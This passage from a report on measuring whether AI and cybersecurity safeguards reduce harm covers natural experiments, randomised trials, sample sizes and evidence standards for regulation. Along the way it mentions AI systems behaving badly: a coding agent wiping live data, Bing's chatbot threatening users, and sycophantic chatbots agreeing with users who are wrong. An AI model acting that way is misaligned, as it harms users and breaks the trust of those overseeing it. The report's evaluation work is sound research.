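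Researchers would therefore have to follow the service's own users, and could compare those on either side of the age limit. A user who turned 18 on 20 November kept access, while one who turned 18 in late February lost it for three months. With their consent, the company could have asked both groups in February about their sleep, mood, any self-harm and, to detect displacement, their use of other chatbots. A three-month age difference should matter little, so any sizeable difference between the groups would probably come from the ban. The company could still run a similar study because users turn 18 every day, but the findings would apply only to people close to that age.

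### Germany's moderation law and attacks on refugees

Researchers have measured harm itself after some compulsory controls in related fields. One example from social media is Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG), which became law in October 2017. Under the act, platforms with more than two million registered users in Germany face fines of up to €50 million if they fail to promptly remove hateful posts that users report.

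More than 1.3 million refugees arrived in 2015 and 2016, and attacks on refugees peaked in early 2016, before the law. In a national before-and-after comparison, a decline that would have happened anyway would probably look like an effect of the law.

Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz (2024), in *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate*, compared places within Germany instead. They reasoned that the law should matter most where many people had been reading hateful posts, and measured this by the number of local Facebook followers of the far-right party AfD per inhabitant. Their data cover 10,080 anti-refugee incidents in 4,466 municipalities from 2016 to 2019. The equation resembles the one for firm fixed effects:

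Y<sub>it</sub> = a<sub>i</sub> + b<sub>t</sub> + θ(F<sub>i</sub> × P<sub>t</sub>) + e<sub>it</sub>

Y<sub>it</sub> is a transformed count of incidents in municipality i in quarter t, F<sub>i</sub> is the number of AfD followers per inhabitant, and P<sub>t</sub> is 1 once the law is in force and 0 before. θ shows whether incidents fell more in municipalities with more followers per inhabitant.

The researchers report that after the law, incidents fell more in municipalities with more AfD followers, by 1 per cent for each standard deviation (a typical difference between municipalities) in followers. Before the law, places with many and few followers had followed similar trends, as the design requires. The result also held when the researchers left out the first quarter of 2016, which contained the worst of the spike. After the law, incidents rose in places with many AfD voters relative to other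 places, whereas they should have fallen more there if the end of the refugee crisis had caused the pattern.

The direction of the effect is better established than its size. For large counts the transformation behaves like a logarithm, so a coefficient of −0.01 means a reduction of about 1 per cent, but this does not hold here because most counts are zero. Before the law, the transformed count averaged 0.12. The researchers' preferred coefficient, −0.009, is 7 or 8 per cent of that, so the true reduction may be several times the published one. The equation also removes anything that changed equally everywhere, including any benefit the law brought to the whole country, so θ cannot be converted directly into a national total.

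To estimate the law's national effect, Jiménez Durán and colleagues used a synthetic control, a weighted mix of 21 other countries that together matched Germany's earlier record of hate crime. After the law, Germany had roughly 250 fewer hate crimes per year than this mix. The researchers ran the same test on homicides, a negative control outcome that the law should not affect, and report that the hate crime result held.

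They also looked for the mechanism. The reduction was twice as large for attacks by several people as for attacks by one. This fits the idea that moderation made attacks harder to organise, but the number of attackers was known for only 9 per cent of incidents. Surveys showed no improvement in attitudes to refugees.

Counting attacks also deals with displacement better than counting posts. The researchers found that the most hateful users' tweets about refugees became 19 per cent less toxic, but their archive contains only tweets that Twitter had not deleted, and users may have posted toxic content elsewhere instead. An attack enters the records no matter where the attackers planned it.

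In 2024 the researchers wrote that the policy implications were "not entirely obvious", partly because they had not measured any loss of free speech. A year later two of them were more definite, writing that the law had "instant online and offline effects" (Müller and Schwarz, 2025, *Online Hate Speech, Offline Harm, and the Case for Content Moderation*).

### Breach notification and identity theft

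American data breach laws are another comparison case, from cybersecurity. They require a firm that loses personal data to tell the people affected, who can then freeze their credit or close accounts. The prospect of having to notify people may also push firms to protect data better. California's law came first, and 44 more states had followed by the end of 2009.

Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, used the different dates on which the laws took effect to compare states with and without a law from 2002 to 2009. They counted the identity thefts that victims in each state reported to the Federal Trade Commission every six months. They controlled for lasting differences between states, nationwide changes in each period, income, unemployment and other kinds of fraud. They found that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data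 breaches by an average of 6.1 percent.

The number of recorded breaches could not be used as the outcome, because firms did not have to disclose breaches until a law was in force.

The comparison would have failed if states had passed laws because identity theft was surging. In an earlier manuscript, Romanosky and colleagues found no sign that states with more theft acted sooner or faster. Chance seems to have had a large influence on the timing. A sponsor of California's law attributed its passage to "a spelling error, an afterthought, an unrelated concern with digital signatures", among other things.

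The 6.1 per cent reduction in identity theft is hard to interpret because the reports cover thefts from every cause, including stolen wallets. Breaches caused at most 35 per cent of the thefts whose cause was known. If the laws cut all identity theft by 6.1 per cent solely by preventing thefts that began with a breach, they must have prevented about 17 per cent of those thefts. The breach notification letters may also have prompted more victims to report thefts, which would make the laws look less effective than they were.

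The estimate has also been unstable. *State Data Breach Notification Laws* (Schneier, 2009) reports that an early version of the study, with data to 2007, found a reduction of only about 2 per cent. The later manuscript, which added two years of data, found 5.7 per cent. Because the estimate roughly tripled, the study supports a modest benefit but does not establish its exact size.

Kesari (2024), in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, revisited the question using two decades of identity theft reports and a synthetic control for states that adopted the laws at different times. The basic duty to notify reduced reports by about 3 to 5 per cent. Laws that also made firms tell a state regulator reduced them by about 10 per cent, as did laws that covered encrypted data. Where firms had to send letters even about breaches they judged low-risk, reports rose by about 5 per cent. The extra letters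 might have led more people to report identity theft, or people might have stopped reading the letters.

So laws with the same name can have quite different effects. An evaluation of "age limits" for chatbots could go wrong in the same way if it averaged the effects of asking users to tick a box and checking their identity documents.

### The EU ban on nudification apps

The European Commission announced that the EU's ban on AI "nudification" apps, which make fake nude images of real people, took effect on 2 December 2026. Researchers could still set up a good test of it. Unlike the limits on Grok, the ban covers many products at once, so users cannot avoid it by switching to another app that obeys the law. The ban began in all member states at the same time, so the comparison group has to come from outside the EU.

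The test needs a record of harm before the ban, measured the same way in the EU and in the comparison countries. A suitable outcome would be the share of people who learned in a given year that someone had made a fake nude image of them. The record should start well before 27 July 2026, when the amendment containing the ban entered into force, because some companies may have withdrawn their apps early. It should also include the months before the Grok surge of December 2025 and January 2026, or the end of that surge would look like a benefit of the ban.

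Countries with new laws of their own would make a poor comparison group. Britain is one such country. TechSpot reports that X restricted Grok there to comply with a law against creating such images.

Helplines and police forces already hold records for the earlier period, but publicity about the ban may encourage more victims to come forward, so their counts could rise even if abuse falls. A survey of randomly chosen people avoids most of this problem. But the ban has already begun, so the survey would have to ask people to date what happened to them in 2025 and 2026, and their memories will fade the longer researchers wait. Visits to the banned apps are easier to count, but they are only a proxy, because people can also make the images with open models.

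The survey would have to be large. If 1 per cent of people discover such an image of themselves each year, researchers would need answers from about 11,000 people in the EU and 11,000 outside it, both before and after the ban, to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a halving of this rate. To have the same chance of detecting a fall of one-fifth, they would need about 75,000 people in each group each time.

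## Randomised deployments

In a randomised deployment, chance decides which users, teams or sites get a safety control, so researchers can be sure that the assignment did not depend on risk. In a natural experiment, where a law or a company determines who gets the control, they have to argue this.

### What chance does to maturity

In the earlier example of 1,000 firms, the useless monitoring tool appeared to cut incidents by 53 per cent because most of its buyers were well run. If the vendor instead gives the tool to 500 of the firms by lottery, about 250 of them will be well run, and so will about 250 of the other 500. Both groups then have an incident rate of about 12.5 per cent, and the apparent benefit disappears. Researchers do not have to measure maturity, because the lottery roughly balances it along with every other characteristic, including those they have not thought of.

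The balance is only approximate. One lottery might give the tool to 240 well-run firms and another to 262. But unlike confounding, this error shrinks as the number of firms grows, and the confidence interval around the result allows for it.

A lottery does not prevent reporting bias, which is why researchers often register their outcomes and analysis before they start a trial.

### Four ways to randomise a safeguard

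The simplest design for an AI provider is a user-level holdout. The provider switches on a new filter for all but a few per cent of accounts, chosen at random, and compares harm in the two groups. Software companies already test new features this way.

Some controls change how a whole office works, so an employer has to assign them by team or site. If a company introduces human review of an AI agent's actions, for example, it can hardly do so for every second employee at the same desk. People in one team tend to have similar outcomes, so each extra person adds less information. The required sample grows by a factor of

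1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of people per team and ρ measures how alike teammates' outcomes are. With 50 people per team and a ρ of only 0.02, the trial needs about twice as many people.

A staggered rollout in random order suits a control that everyone will get eventually. If a company can equip only ten offices a month, it can draw lots for the order and compare the equipped offices with those still waiting. The analysis has to adjust for the date, because more offices have the control in later months. The comparison ends when the last office gets the control, so this design provides little evidence about long-term effects.

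Random encouragement works for optional controls. Suppose a chatbot provider invites a random half of parents to switch on safety settings. Of those invited, 30 per cent do so, compared with 10 per cent of the rest. If 9 in 1,000 children come to harm in the invited group and 10 in 1,000 in the other, the effect on children whose parents responded to the invitation is

(9 − 10) / (0.30 − 0.10) = −5 per 1,000

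This assumes that the invitation affects harm only through the settings. If it also prompts parents to talk to their children about chatbots, the estimated effect of the settings will include any benefit from those conversations. The Illinois wellness study used a similar design.

### Phishing training at UC San Diego Health

One of the best trials of a widespread safeguard comes from cybersecurity, which this report uses as a comparison. Many employers send their staff fake phishing emails and show a page of advice to anyone who clicks the link. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues report an eight-month trial of this training in 2023 at UC San Diego Health, a large American healthcare organisation. The trial used ten emails and covered 19,789 employees.

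Researchers randomly assigned each employee to one of five groups of up to about 3,950 people. Four groups each got a different kind of training page, either static or interactive, and either general or specific to the email. Employees in the control group who clicked saw only an error message. Each employee received one email a month, in random order.

Averaged over the ten emails, about 13.8 per cent of the control group clicked, and the rate in the trained groups was 1.7 percentage points lower. The training therefore prevented about one click for every 59 fake emails. The researchers' statistical model estimates a relative reduction of 9.5 per cent. That may be slightly too low, because the model adjusts for how often each employee had clicked before, which the training could have changed. The simple averages give a relative reduction of 12 or 13 per cent.

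UC San Diego's *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don’t Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams* rounds the result to a 2 per cent lower likelihood of clicking. This is an absolute difference, and a reader who took it as a relative reduction would think the training was about a fifth as effective as it was.

The choice of email affected click rates far more than the training did. Nearly 31 per cent of recipients clicked on an email about a supposed change to the vacation policy, compared with under 2 per cent for a request to reset an Outlook password. If the hospital had sent the vacation email first and the password email last, with no control group, training would have appeared to reduce clicks by 94 per cent. Ho and colleagues point out that some earlier studies credited training with a fall in clicks over time without using a control group.

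The training had little chance to work because few employees engaged with it. More than half of the visits to a training page ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24 per cent of the sessions. Many never saw a page, since it appeared only after a click. The share of employees who had clicked at least once rose steadily from 10 per cent in the first month to 56 per cent in the eighth, so on average roughly 30 per cent could have seen a page before each new email. If only they benefited, their click rate fell by about 6 points. The 1.7-point figure is the effect of running the programme, which is what an employer pays for, but it understates the effect of landing on a training page.

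Employees who had completed an interactive session were 19 per cent less likely to click later than others in the interactive groups. This comparison is not randomised, because employees chose whether to finish. Ho and colleagues argue that selection is unlikely to explain the whole difference, since people who finished a static page did no better than those who left. But finishing an interactive session required answering every question, while finishing a static page required only clicking a button at the end, so the people who finished each type may differ in conscientiousness.

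The trial also showed that employees who had recently taken the annual security course clicked about as often as those who had taken it long ago. However, the course dates were not randomised, and every employee had to take the course. A benefit that lasted for years would produce the same result, because employees would be equally well protected whether they had taken the course last month or last winter.

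An earlier trial, reported in *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), had a worse result. Half of the participants got a voluntary training page after clicking on a phishing email, and half did not. By the end, 801 people in the trained half had clicked on two or more phishing emails, compared with 647 in the untrained half. Training may have given some employees a false sense of security, but the trial tested only one kind of page, and other kinds could do better.

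### Why surveys and claims credit training with more

In Marsh's 2023 data, firms that trained their staff had 43 per cent fewer insurance claims, and IBM lists training among the factors associated with lower breach costs. Ho and colleagues also cite a study of 7,089 Korean organisations in which more time spent on training was associated with fewer incidents. The San Diego trial found a much smaller benefit, partly because it measured a different outcome.

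If half of all claims began with a phishing email and those claims fell in proportion to clicks, a 12 per cent fall in clicks would reduce total claims by 6 per cent, leaving most of Marsh's 43 per cent unexplained. The true share is probably lower than half, since Ho and colleagues cite an IBM estimate that phishing caused 16 per cent of breaches. Claims might also fall by less than clicks do, because an attacker often needs only one victim. If 50 employees receive a phishing email, the chance that at least one of them clicks is over 99 per cent whether the click rate is 13.8 per cent or 12 per cent.

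Other differences favour training. A course can teach staff to check unusual payment requests or to report suspicious emails quickly, and the trial measured neither. Marsh also compared firms that trained their staff with firms that did not, whereas everyone in the San Diego trial had to take the annual course. So the trial measured the benefit of adding training pages to that course, which should be smaller than the benefit of having any training.

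Even so, confounding probably accounts for most of the gap. Marsh's ratio of 1.76 for training has an E-value of only 2.9, so a hidden factor would not have to be very strong to explain it. A firm that gives its staff no security training probably neglects much else. The trial cannot show exactly how much of the gap is due to confounding, because nobody has randomised training across firms and counted their claims.

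Comparisons without random assignment can also make training look harmful. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed logs on 19,341 university employees. People who had clicked on one fake email, and so had seen a training page, clicked on the next one 20 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for everyone else. Most of that gap reflects lasting differences between people. After adjusting for those differences and for each person's history, the researchers estimated that clicking and then seeing the page had an effect of 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. They could not separate the effect of the page from that of the click, because everyone who clicked was sent to the page.

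### An AI check on clinicians in Kenya

Some of the largest randomised tests of an AI system in a safety role took place at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Kenya. Its AI Consult tool, which runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o, reads a clinician's notes during a visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The clinician must acknowledge a red alert but may ignore the advice. Because the tool checks human decisions, the tests are a comparison case for safeguards on AI systems themselves.

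*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports on a rollout that gave an AI decision support tool to a random half of the clinicians at each clinic. A separate trial, funded by the Gates Foundation, began in the same network four days after the rollout ended. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of that trial.

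| | January–April 2025 | April–July 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clinicians | 57 with the tool, 49 without | 52 with the tool, 51 without |
| Visits or patients | 39,849 visits, of which doctors rated 5,666 | 9,347 patients analysed, with ratings for 2,000 |
| Doctors' ratings | 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with the tool | Odds of an appropriate diagnosis or treatment plan about 1.7 times as high with the tool |
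| Patients' outcomes | 3.8% not feeling better with the tool, 4.3% without | Treatment failed for 2.2% with the tool, 2.0% without |

Neither difference in patients' outcomes is statistically significant. The ratings improved in both studies, but they are a proxy outcome. The doctors who rated the care saw only the written record, and a tool that flags gaps in notes will improve the notes. In the rollout, errors in recording the patient's history fell the most, by 32 per cent. Some of the fall in "diagnostic errors" could come from better documentation rather than better diagnosis. The doctors also disagreed a good deal about what counted as an error.

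OpenAI funded the rollout study, helped to analyse it and selected the doctors who rated the visits, though those doctors did not know which clinicians had the tool. The study also tested the software together with coaching. In the first month, before the coaching began, clinicians often left red alerts unresolved, and treatment errors fell by only 4 per cent, a result that could easily be due to chance. Penda then sent coaches to the clinicians who had the tool and told each of them how they ranked against their colleagues. The 13 per cent reduction comes from the weeks that followed, so a clinic that buys the tool without the coaching should expect a smaller one.

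Agweyu and colleagues chose an outcome much closer to harm. They counted treatment as a failure if, within 14 days, the patient returned with the same symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis. The raw failure rate was slightly lower for clinicians without the tool. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with the tool, with a 95 per cent interval from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher. The adjustment matters because only 103 clinicians were randomised, and the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics. In one clinic, clinicians with the tool saw 329 patients and those without it saw 24.

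The researchers had planned the trial to detect a fall in failures from 2 to 1 per cent. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a fall from 2 to 1.5 per cent, they would have needed about 16,000 patients per group, with the same allowance for similarity among patients who share a clinician. The trial therefore makes a very large benefit unlikely but does not rule out a smaller, useful one.

Clinicians in the comparison group may also have learned from the tool. Korom and colleagues found that users began to avoid mistakes before any alert appeared. If some of these users were in the comparison group of the later trial, they would already have been making fewer mistakes, and the tool would look less effective than it is.

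Michigan Public (2026) reported that a clinician in Nairobi credits the tool with catching an infant's heart defect that she would otherwise have missed. This is compatible with the trial's result, because a tool could save a few children a year without visibly changing a failure rate of 2 per cent, especially since a missed heart defect may not cause trouble within 14 days. The trial could miss rare harms in the same way. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* describes the tool as safe, but Agweyu and colleagues warn that the trial was too small to detect rare severe harms. In the trial, 14 patients died or were hospitalised with the tool and 17 without it, and detecting a modest difference in such events would take more than 100,000 patients.

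### Warnings and prompts in chatbots and on Twitter

Trials of safeguards in chatbots have mostly been small or have measured what people said immediately afterwards. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested warnings about sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. In total, 2,610 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot instructed to take their side. They were randomly assigned to see no label, a label stating that the chatbot was AI, a warning that it might agree with them when they were wrong, or that warning plus a sentence about harm to relationships.

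The plain AI label had no detectable effect on any measured outcome. The two stronger warnings slightly reduced people's trust in the chatbot, but people remained about as sure that they had been in the right and about as willing to make up.

The paper's title is a little too definite about this. The researchers decided in advance that a benefit of 0.15 standard deviations would matter, and that they would count a warning as ineffective only if the data ruled out a benefit that large. The data did rule this out for the longest warning's effect on people's willingness to make up. But the two stronger warnings could still have improved people's judgement of whether they were in the right by up to 0.19 or 0.20. The estimated benefits, 0.08 and 0.09, are not much smaller than the statistically significant 0.11 drop in how objective the chatbot seemed. Warnings may have a small effect on judgement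 that this trial could not detect.

Randomised trials can also measure how longer use affects wellbeing. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a trial that compared text and voice chatbots over an extended period. It tested designs rather than a safeguard. The trial found that text chatbots led to worse outcomes than voice ones after adjustment for how long people used them. That adjustment weakens the protection against bias that random assignment gave, because if one design makes people chat for longer, comparing users with equal chatting time means comparing different kinds of people.

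In August 2025, OpenAI added reminders to take a break during long ChatGPT sessions (9to5Mac, *OpenAI updating ChatGPT to encourage healthier use*, 2025). The company said it would keep tuning when they appear so that they "feel natural and helpful". It could have tested the reminders by showing them to only a random half of users, but no such trial appears to be public. In *Safety Nudges*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) studied a browser tool that flags chatbot replies with worrying features such as flattery or invented facts. Nearly all of its 45 users said they had become more aware of possible harms, but the researchers found no clear change in behaviour. With so few people over two weeks, they could have missed a real change or mistaken an ordinary fluctuation for one.

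Twitter ran an earlier and far larger trial in 2021. When users were about to post a reply that its software rated as offensive, a prompt asked whether they wanted to review it first. *Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2021) reports that Twitter randomly assigned 219,052 users to get the prompts or not. Over six weeks, those with prompts posted 6.4 per cent fewer offensive replies, 5.80 per person compared with 6.20. The prompts did not noticeably reduce the total number of replies they posted.

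Users revised or cancelled 31 per cent of the replies that triggered a prompt, far more than 6.4 per cent. Twitter showed nobody more than two prompts a day, and some revised replies were presumably still offensive. Users also became more likely to post a reply unchanged as they saw more prompts, so a two-day trial would have found a larger effect than a permanent prompt could sustain.

Twitter used the same software to trigger the prompts and to count offensive replies. Some users may have learned to reword insults so that the software missed them, which would have counted as a drop in offensive replies. Having people rate a sample of replies without knowing which group each writer was in would have shown whether this happened.

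*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), an academic study, is the nearest thing to a randomised test of a safeguard on an AI system with harm as the outcome. It tested two GPT-4 tutors in high-school mathematics classes with nearly a thousand students. According to a summary under the paper's earlier title, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, students who had practised with the plain version did 17 per cent worse after losing access than students who had never had it. A version with added safeguards largely removed this harm. The harm is mild, but the researchers measured it directly in the students' unaided work.

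No AI developer appears to have published a randomised trial of a safeguard on its own model with harm to people as the outcome.

### How many users a trial needs

Rare harms need very large trials. Suppose a harm strikes a share p<sub>1</sub> of users without a safeguard and p<sub>2</sub> with it. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the number of users needed in each group is

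n = (1.96 + 0.84)<sup>2</sup> × [p<sub>1</sub>(1 − p<sub>1</sub>) + p<sub>2</sub>(1 − p<sub>2</sub>)] / (p<sub>1</sub> − p<sub>2</sub>)<sup>2</sup>

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent chance. If the harm affects 1 user in 100,000 and the safeguard halves it, then p<sub>1</sub> is 0.00001, p<sub>2</sub> is 0.000005 and n is about 4.7 million. The expected number of cases would be about 47 in the group without the safeguard and 24 in the group with it, so the result of a trial of 9.4 million people would depend on about 70 cases. If the safeguard prevented only a fifth of the harm, each group would need about 35 million users.

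A university couldn't run a trial this large, but the largest chatbot providers could. The groups don't have to be equal in size. A provider with 100 million users could withhold the safeguard from about 3.2 million of them and give it to the rest.

Cases are harder to find than users, because a provider does not know which users went to hospital. If researchers learn of only half the cases, they need twice as many users to observe the same number. They would miss cases at the same rate in both groups unless the safeguard affects reporting, for example by encouraging people to seek help.

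Researchers could enrol fewer people by using Twitter's design. Twitter enrolled users only when they first wrote something that would trigger the prompt, which kept out people whom the safeguard could not affect. Suppose that all cases of a harm occur among the 1 per cent of users who discuss suicide with a chatbot. Their risk is then 1 in 1,000, and the trial needs only about 47,000 people per group. The provider would still need millions of users to find that many, but researchers would have to ask for consent and medical records from fewer than 100,000 people.

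More common outcomes need much smaller trials. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an OpenAI estimate that about 0.15 per cent of weekly ChatGPT users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. A trial with about 31,000 users per group could detect a halving of that share. Signs of attachment in users' messages are a proxy outcome, so if a break reminder reduced them, researchers would still need to test whether users' lives improved.

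### Withholding a safeguard

One objection to a trial is that it leaves some people unprotected. In the example with 100 million users, if the safeguard works, about 16 people in the holdout are harmed because they don't have it. A provider that already had good evidence of the benefit could not justify withholding the safeguard.

Most AI safeguards are expected to reduce harm, but nobody has credible evidence that they do. The heart drugs tested in the CAST trial also seemed sure to help, but the trial found that they increased deaths. A crisis message that interrupts a distressed user might save lives, or it might end the only conversation that person was willing to have. If experts honestly disagree about which is more likely, a trial can randomly assign users to see the message or not without knowingly treating either group worse.

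Providers can also limit the harm to people in the trial. With a staggered rollout, nobody waits longer for the safeguard than the rollout would have taken anyway. Where withholding all protection would be wrong, a provider can compare two versions of a safeguard, such as a helpline number and an offer to connect the user to a counsellor. An independent board can stop the trial early if one group does clearly worse. The trial in Kenya had such a board, which reviewed safety after the first 1,000 patients and had to be told of any death within 48 hours.

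Consent is more difficult. Patients and clinicians in that trial gave written consent. At UC San Diego Health, employees knew that their employer sent fake phishing emails but not when, and the university's ethics board did not classify the analysis of the anonymous data as human-subjects research. Twitter relied on an internal review. Asking every user for consent would bias some trials, because people who have just read about a test of prompts meant to discourage offensive posts may behave better for a while. But a company that tests safeguards on distressed teenagers with only its own lawyers' approval requires a great deal of trust. Outside ethical review and publication of the results, whatever they are, would be reasonable conditions for waiving individual consent.

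Companies that launch a safeguard for everyone at once are also experimenting on their users, because they do not know whether it works. Finding out is much harder than it would be with a randomised launch.

### Users who affect one another

A simple trial relies on the assumption that one user's safeguard does not affect another user's outcome. Twitter's prompts broke this assumption, though beneficially. Users who got prompts also received fewer offensive replies from other people, some of whom may have been in the comparison group.

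The error can be much larger when blocked users can ask friends for help. Suppose ten pupils at a school each want to make a fake nude image of a classmate, and a filter covers five of their accounts. Three of those five ask a friend without the filter to make the image. The filtered accounts produce no images and the unfiltered ones produce eight, so the filter appears to prevent every image, but the total has fallen only from ten to eight. Assigning the filter by school, or counting victims instead of images per account, would give a much more accurate estimate.

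In other trials, the groups become too similar. Penda's clinicians shared buildings and could discuss cases, and a software error briefly gave the tool to some clinicians in the comparison group. This kind of mixing usually makes a safeguard look less effective than it is.

### Attackers who adapt

Trials are less reliable for safeguards against determined attackers. If a filter covers 1 per cent of accounts, attackers have little reason to study it, and an attacker who runs into it can open another account. Once it covers everyone, somebody will look for a way round it and may post the method online. The trial would then have overstated the lasting benefit.

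A provider can partly deal with this by assigning the filter by device or payment method, so that users can't avoid it by opening a new account, and by keeping a small holdout for months after the launch to see whether the benefit fades. Red-teaming fills some of the remaining gap, because testers can attack the filter as hard as they like before it covers everyone, which shows what skilled attackers can do. A trial shows what ordinary users do, so a safeguard that faces both groups needs both tests.

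Adaptation matters less when harm is accidental. A coding agent that deletes data by mistake is not trying to bypass its permission limits, and a teenager who chats late into the night is rarely looking for a way around a break reminder.

### Results that may not transfer

The Kenyan trial ran in one private network of urban clinics that already audited its care, so there was probably less room for improvement than in an ordinary clinic. It also tested one version of one model, so Agweyu and colleagues describe their results as a "temporal benchmark". Newer models had replaced that model by the time they published.

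Like trials, insurance studies and laboratory tests describe particular firms or models at a particular time, so their results may not carry over to others. They are usually also confounded or rely on a proxy outcome. The best remedy is to repeat the trial. A chatbot provider can do this easily by keeping a small random holdout group each time it changes a safeguard, provided the safeguard is ethical to withhold. If the benefit is similar across several models and countries, it will probably carry over to the next model or country.

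### Catastrophes

Nobody will run a trial that leaves a random group of users free to ask for help with a biological weapon. Such a trial would be unethical, and biological attacks are too rare for it to measure.

A randomised trial can still test parts of the argument for such safeguards. The risk model by Clymer and colleagues depends on guesses about how long people keep trying and how long account bans delay them. A provider could randomly assign people it has banned for ordinary misuse, such as fraud, to one of two identity checks and record how many return and how soon. Fraudsters may be more or less persistent than would-be mass killers, so experts would still have to adjust the result, but they would be starting from a measurement.

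## How strong the evidence should be before a safeguard is made compulsory

A compulsory safeguard applies to companies and users who would not have chosen it, so lawmakers have to decide how much evidence to require before they impose one. If they require too little, companies pay for controls that do nothing or add harm, but if they require too much, people come to harm while researchers collect data. The right amount depends on how bad each mistake would be, so it differs between safeguards.

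### The argument over evidence-based AI policy

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks from advanced AI, and called for rules based on "empirical evidence and science". Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, quote the veto alongside an article by 17 researchers led by Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University. The researchers argued that evidence of a risk should meet a high standard before governments adopt "highly committal policy" to address it.

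They still wanted governments to act in the meantime. Their article also called for evaluation, red-teaming, incident reporting and monitoring, and supporters of this approach have since made more specific proposals. For example, governments could require developers to publish their safety practices, and could protect outside researchers from lawsuits when they test a model's safeguards in good faith. Experts could also agree in advance which findings should lead to which rules. People who disagree about whether a risk is real might still agree on what to do if a particular test confirmed it.

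Casper and colleagues object that the existing evidence is skewed, so a government that waits for evidence before acting will neglect some risks. Companies choose what to disclose, and Microsoft never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing chatbot threatened some users in 2023. Researchers also tend to study whatever is easy to measure. A new kind of disaster leaves no data before it happens; the space shuttle *Challenger*, for example, flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986.

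Industries that expect regulation also gain from delay. Casper and colleagues quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who came to see a demand for scientific proof as "always a formula for inaction and delay". They add that five of the 17 researchers had company ties that the article did not disclose. The researchers have listed such ties in later work. Neither these ties nor the tobacco industry's misuse of similar words refutes the argument.

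The two sides disagree less than this exchange suggests. Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with their systems, from process rules, which limit how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a required nutrition label is a process rule. They accept that limited knowledge can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule. A compulsory content filter changes what a product does for its users, so it is closer to a substantive rule, and both sides would want fairly good evidence before requiring it.

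They differ more over process rules. Casper and colleagues list 15 measures that governments could adopt immediately, including registration of advanced models, outside risk assessments, and whistleblower protection. They argue partly that a company required to write down a danger has a strong reason to fix it, because courts can make the company hand over internal documents. Without such a requirement, lawyers advise engineers to keep dangers out of their emails.

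These measures would be cheap, and governments would learn much more about the risks from them. But none of the 15 requires a developer to compare harm with and without a safeguard, so a government could adopt them all and still not know whether content filters work. Reports on a model's impact after release come closest to such a comparison, but incident counts alone do not isolate a safeguard's effect.

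The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma": policymakers who act early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. The report recommends no particular policy. The risk of entrenchment is still a reason to consider how easily a requirement can be reversed, since an early mistake does far less harm if lawmakers can undo it.

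### How medicine separates evidence from advice

Panels that write medical guidelines often have to advise doctors before good trials exist. Many use a system called GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). A GRADE panel rates how certain the evidence is and, separately, decides how strongly to recommend the treatment.

The panel rates certainty as high, moderate, low or very low. Randomised trials start at high and observational studies at low. The panel lowers the rating if the studies are biased, if their results disagree, if they cover different patients or outcomes from those in question (indirectness), if they contain too few cases (imprecision), or if researchers seem to have left unfavourable studies unpublished. It can raise the rating of observational studies if the effect is very large, if larger doses have larger effects, or if the remaining confounding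 would have hidden the effect instead of creating it.

Under GRADE, a recommendation is either strong or conditional. Panels decide which by weighing the certainty of the evidence, the balance of benefits and harms, the cost, and how much patients differ in what they want. They usually avoid strong recommendations when certainty is low, but GRADE allows exceptions, mainly for life-threatening situations. In 2007 a World Health Organization panel strongly recommended the drug oseltamivir for people with H5N1 bird flu, although it rated the certainty of the evidence as very low. Most known patients had died, and the drug's side effects were mild in comparison.

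A panel might rate two AI controls from earlier sections as follows. The first is a temporary database for a coding agent's software tests, which would have kept Replit's agent away from the live data. The second is Character.AI's exclusion of under-18s from open-ended chats.

| | Temporary database for a coding agent's tests | No open-ended companion chats for under-18s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best evidence | Agents wiped live data in about half of sessions without it and in none of 15 with it | No published comparison of outcomes |
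| Reasons to lower the rating | Researchers rebuilt one incident and did not study working firms (indirectness); few sessions (imprecision) | No estimate of the effect at all |
| Certainty | Low | Very low |
| Cost and possible harm | Some engineering time | Teenagers lose company and perhaps support, and may move to a less careful service |
| Recommendation | Strong | Conditional |

The two certainty ratings are only one step apart, so most of the difference between the recommendations comes from the row on cost and harm. An engineer who sets up an unnecessary temporary database wastes an afternoon or two, while a country that wrongly excludes teenagers from companion chatbots may take something valuable from some of them. Bengio and colleagues describe the evidence on how AI companions affect mental health as mixed, so either a benefit or a harm is plausible.

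Under GRADE, governments can adopt a strong recommendation as policy in most situations, but a conditional one requires substantial debate among the people it affects. Doctors can still treat an unusual patient differently, even when a recommendation is strong. A law usually allows less discretion, so it needs either better evidence or well-drafted exceptions.

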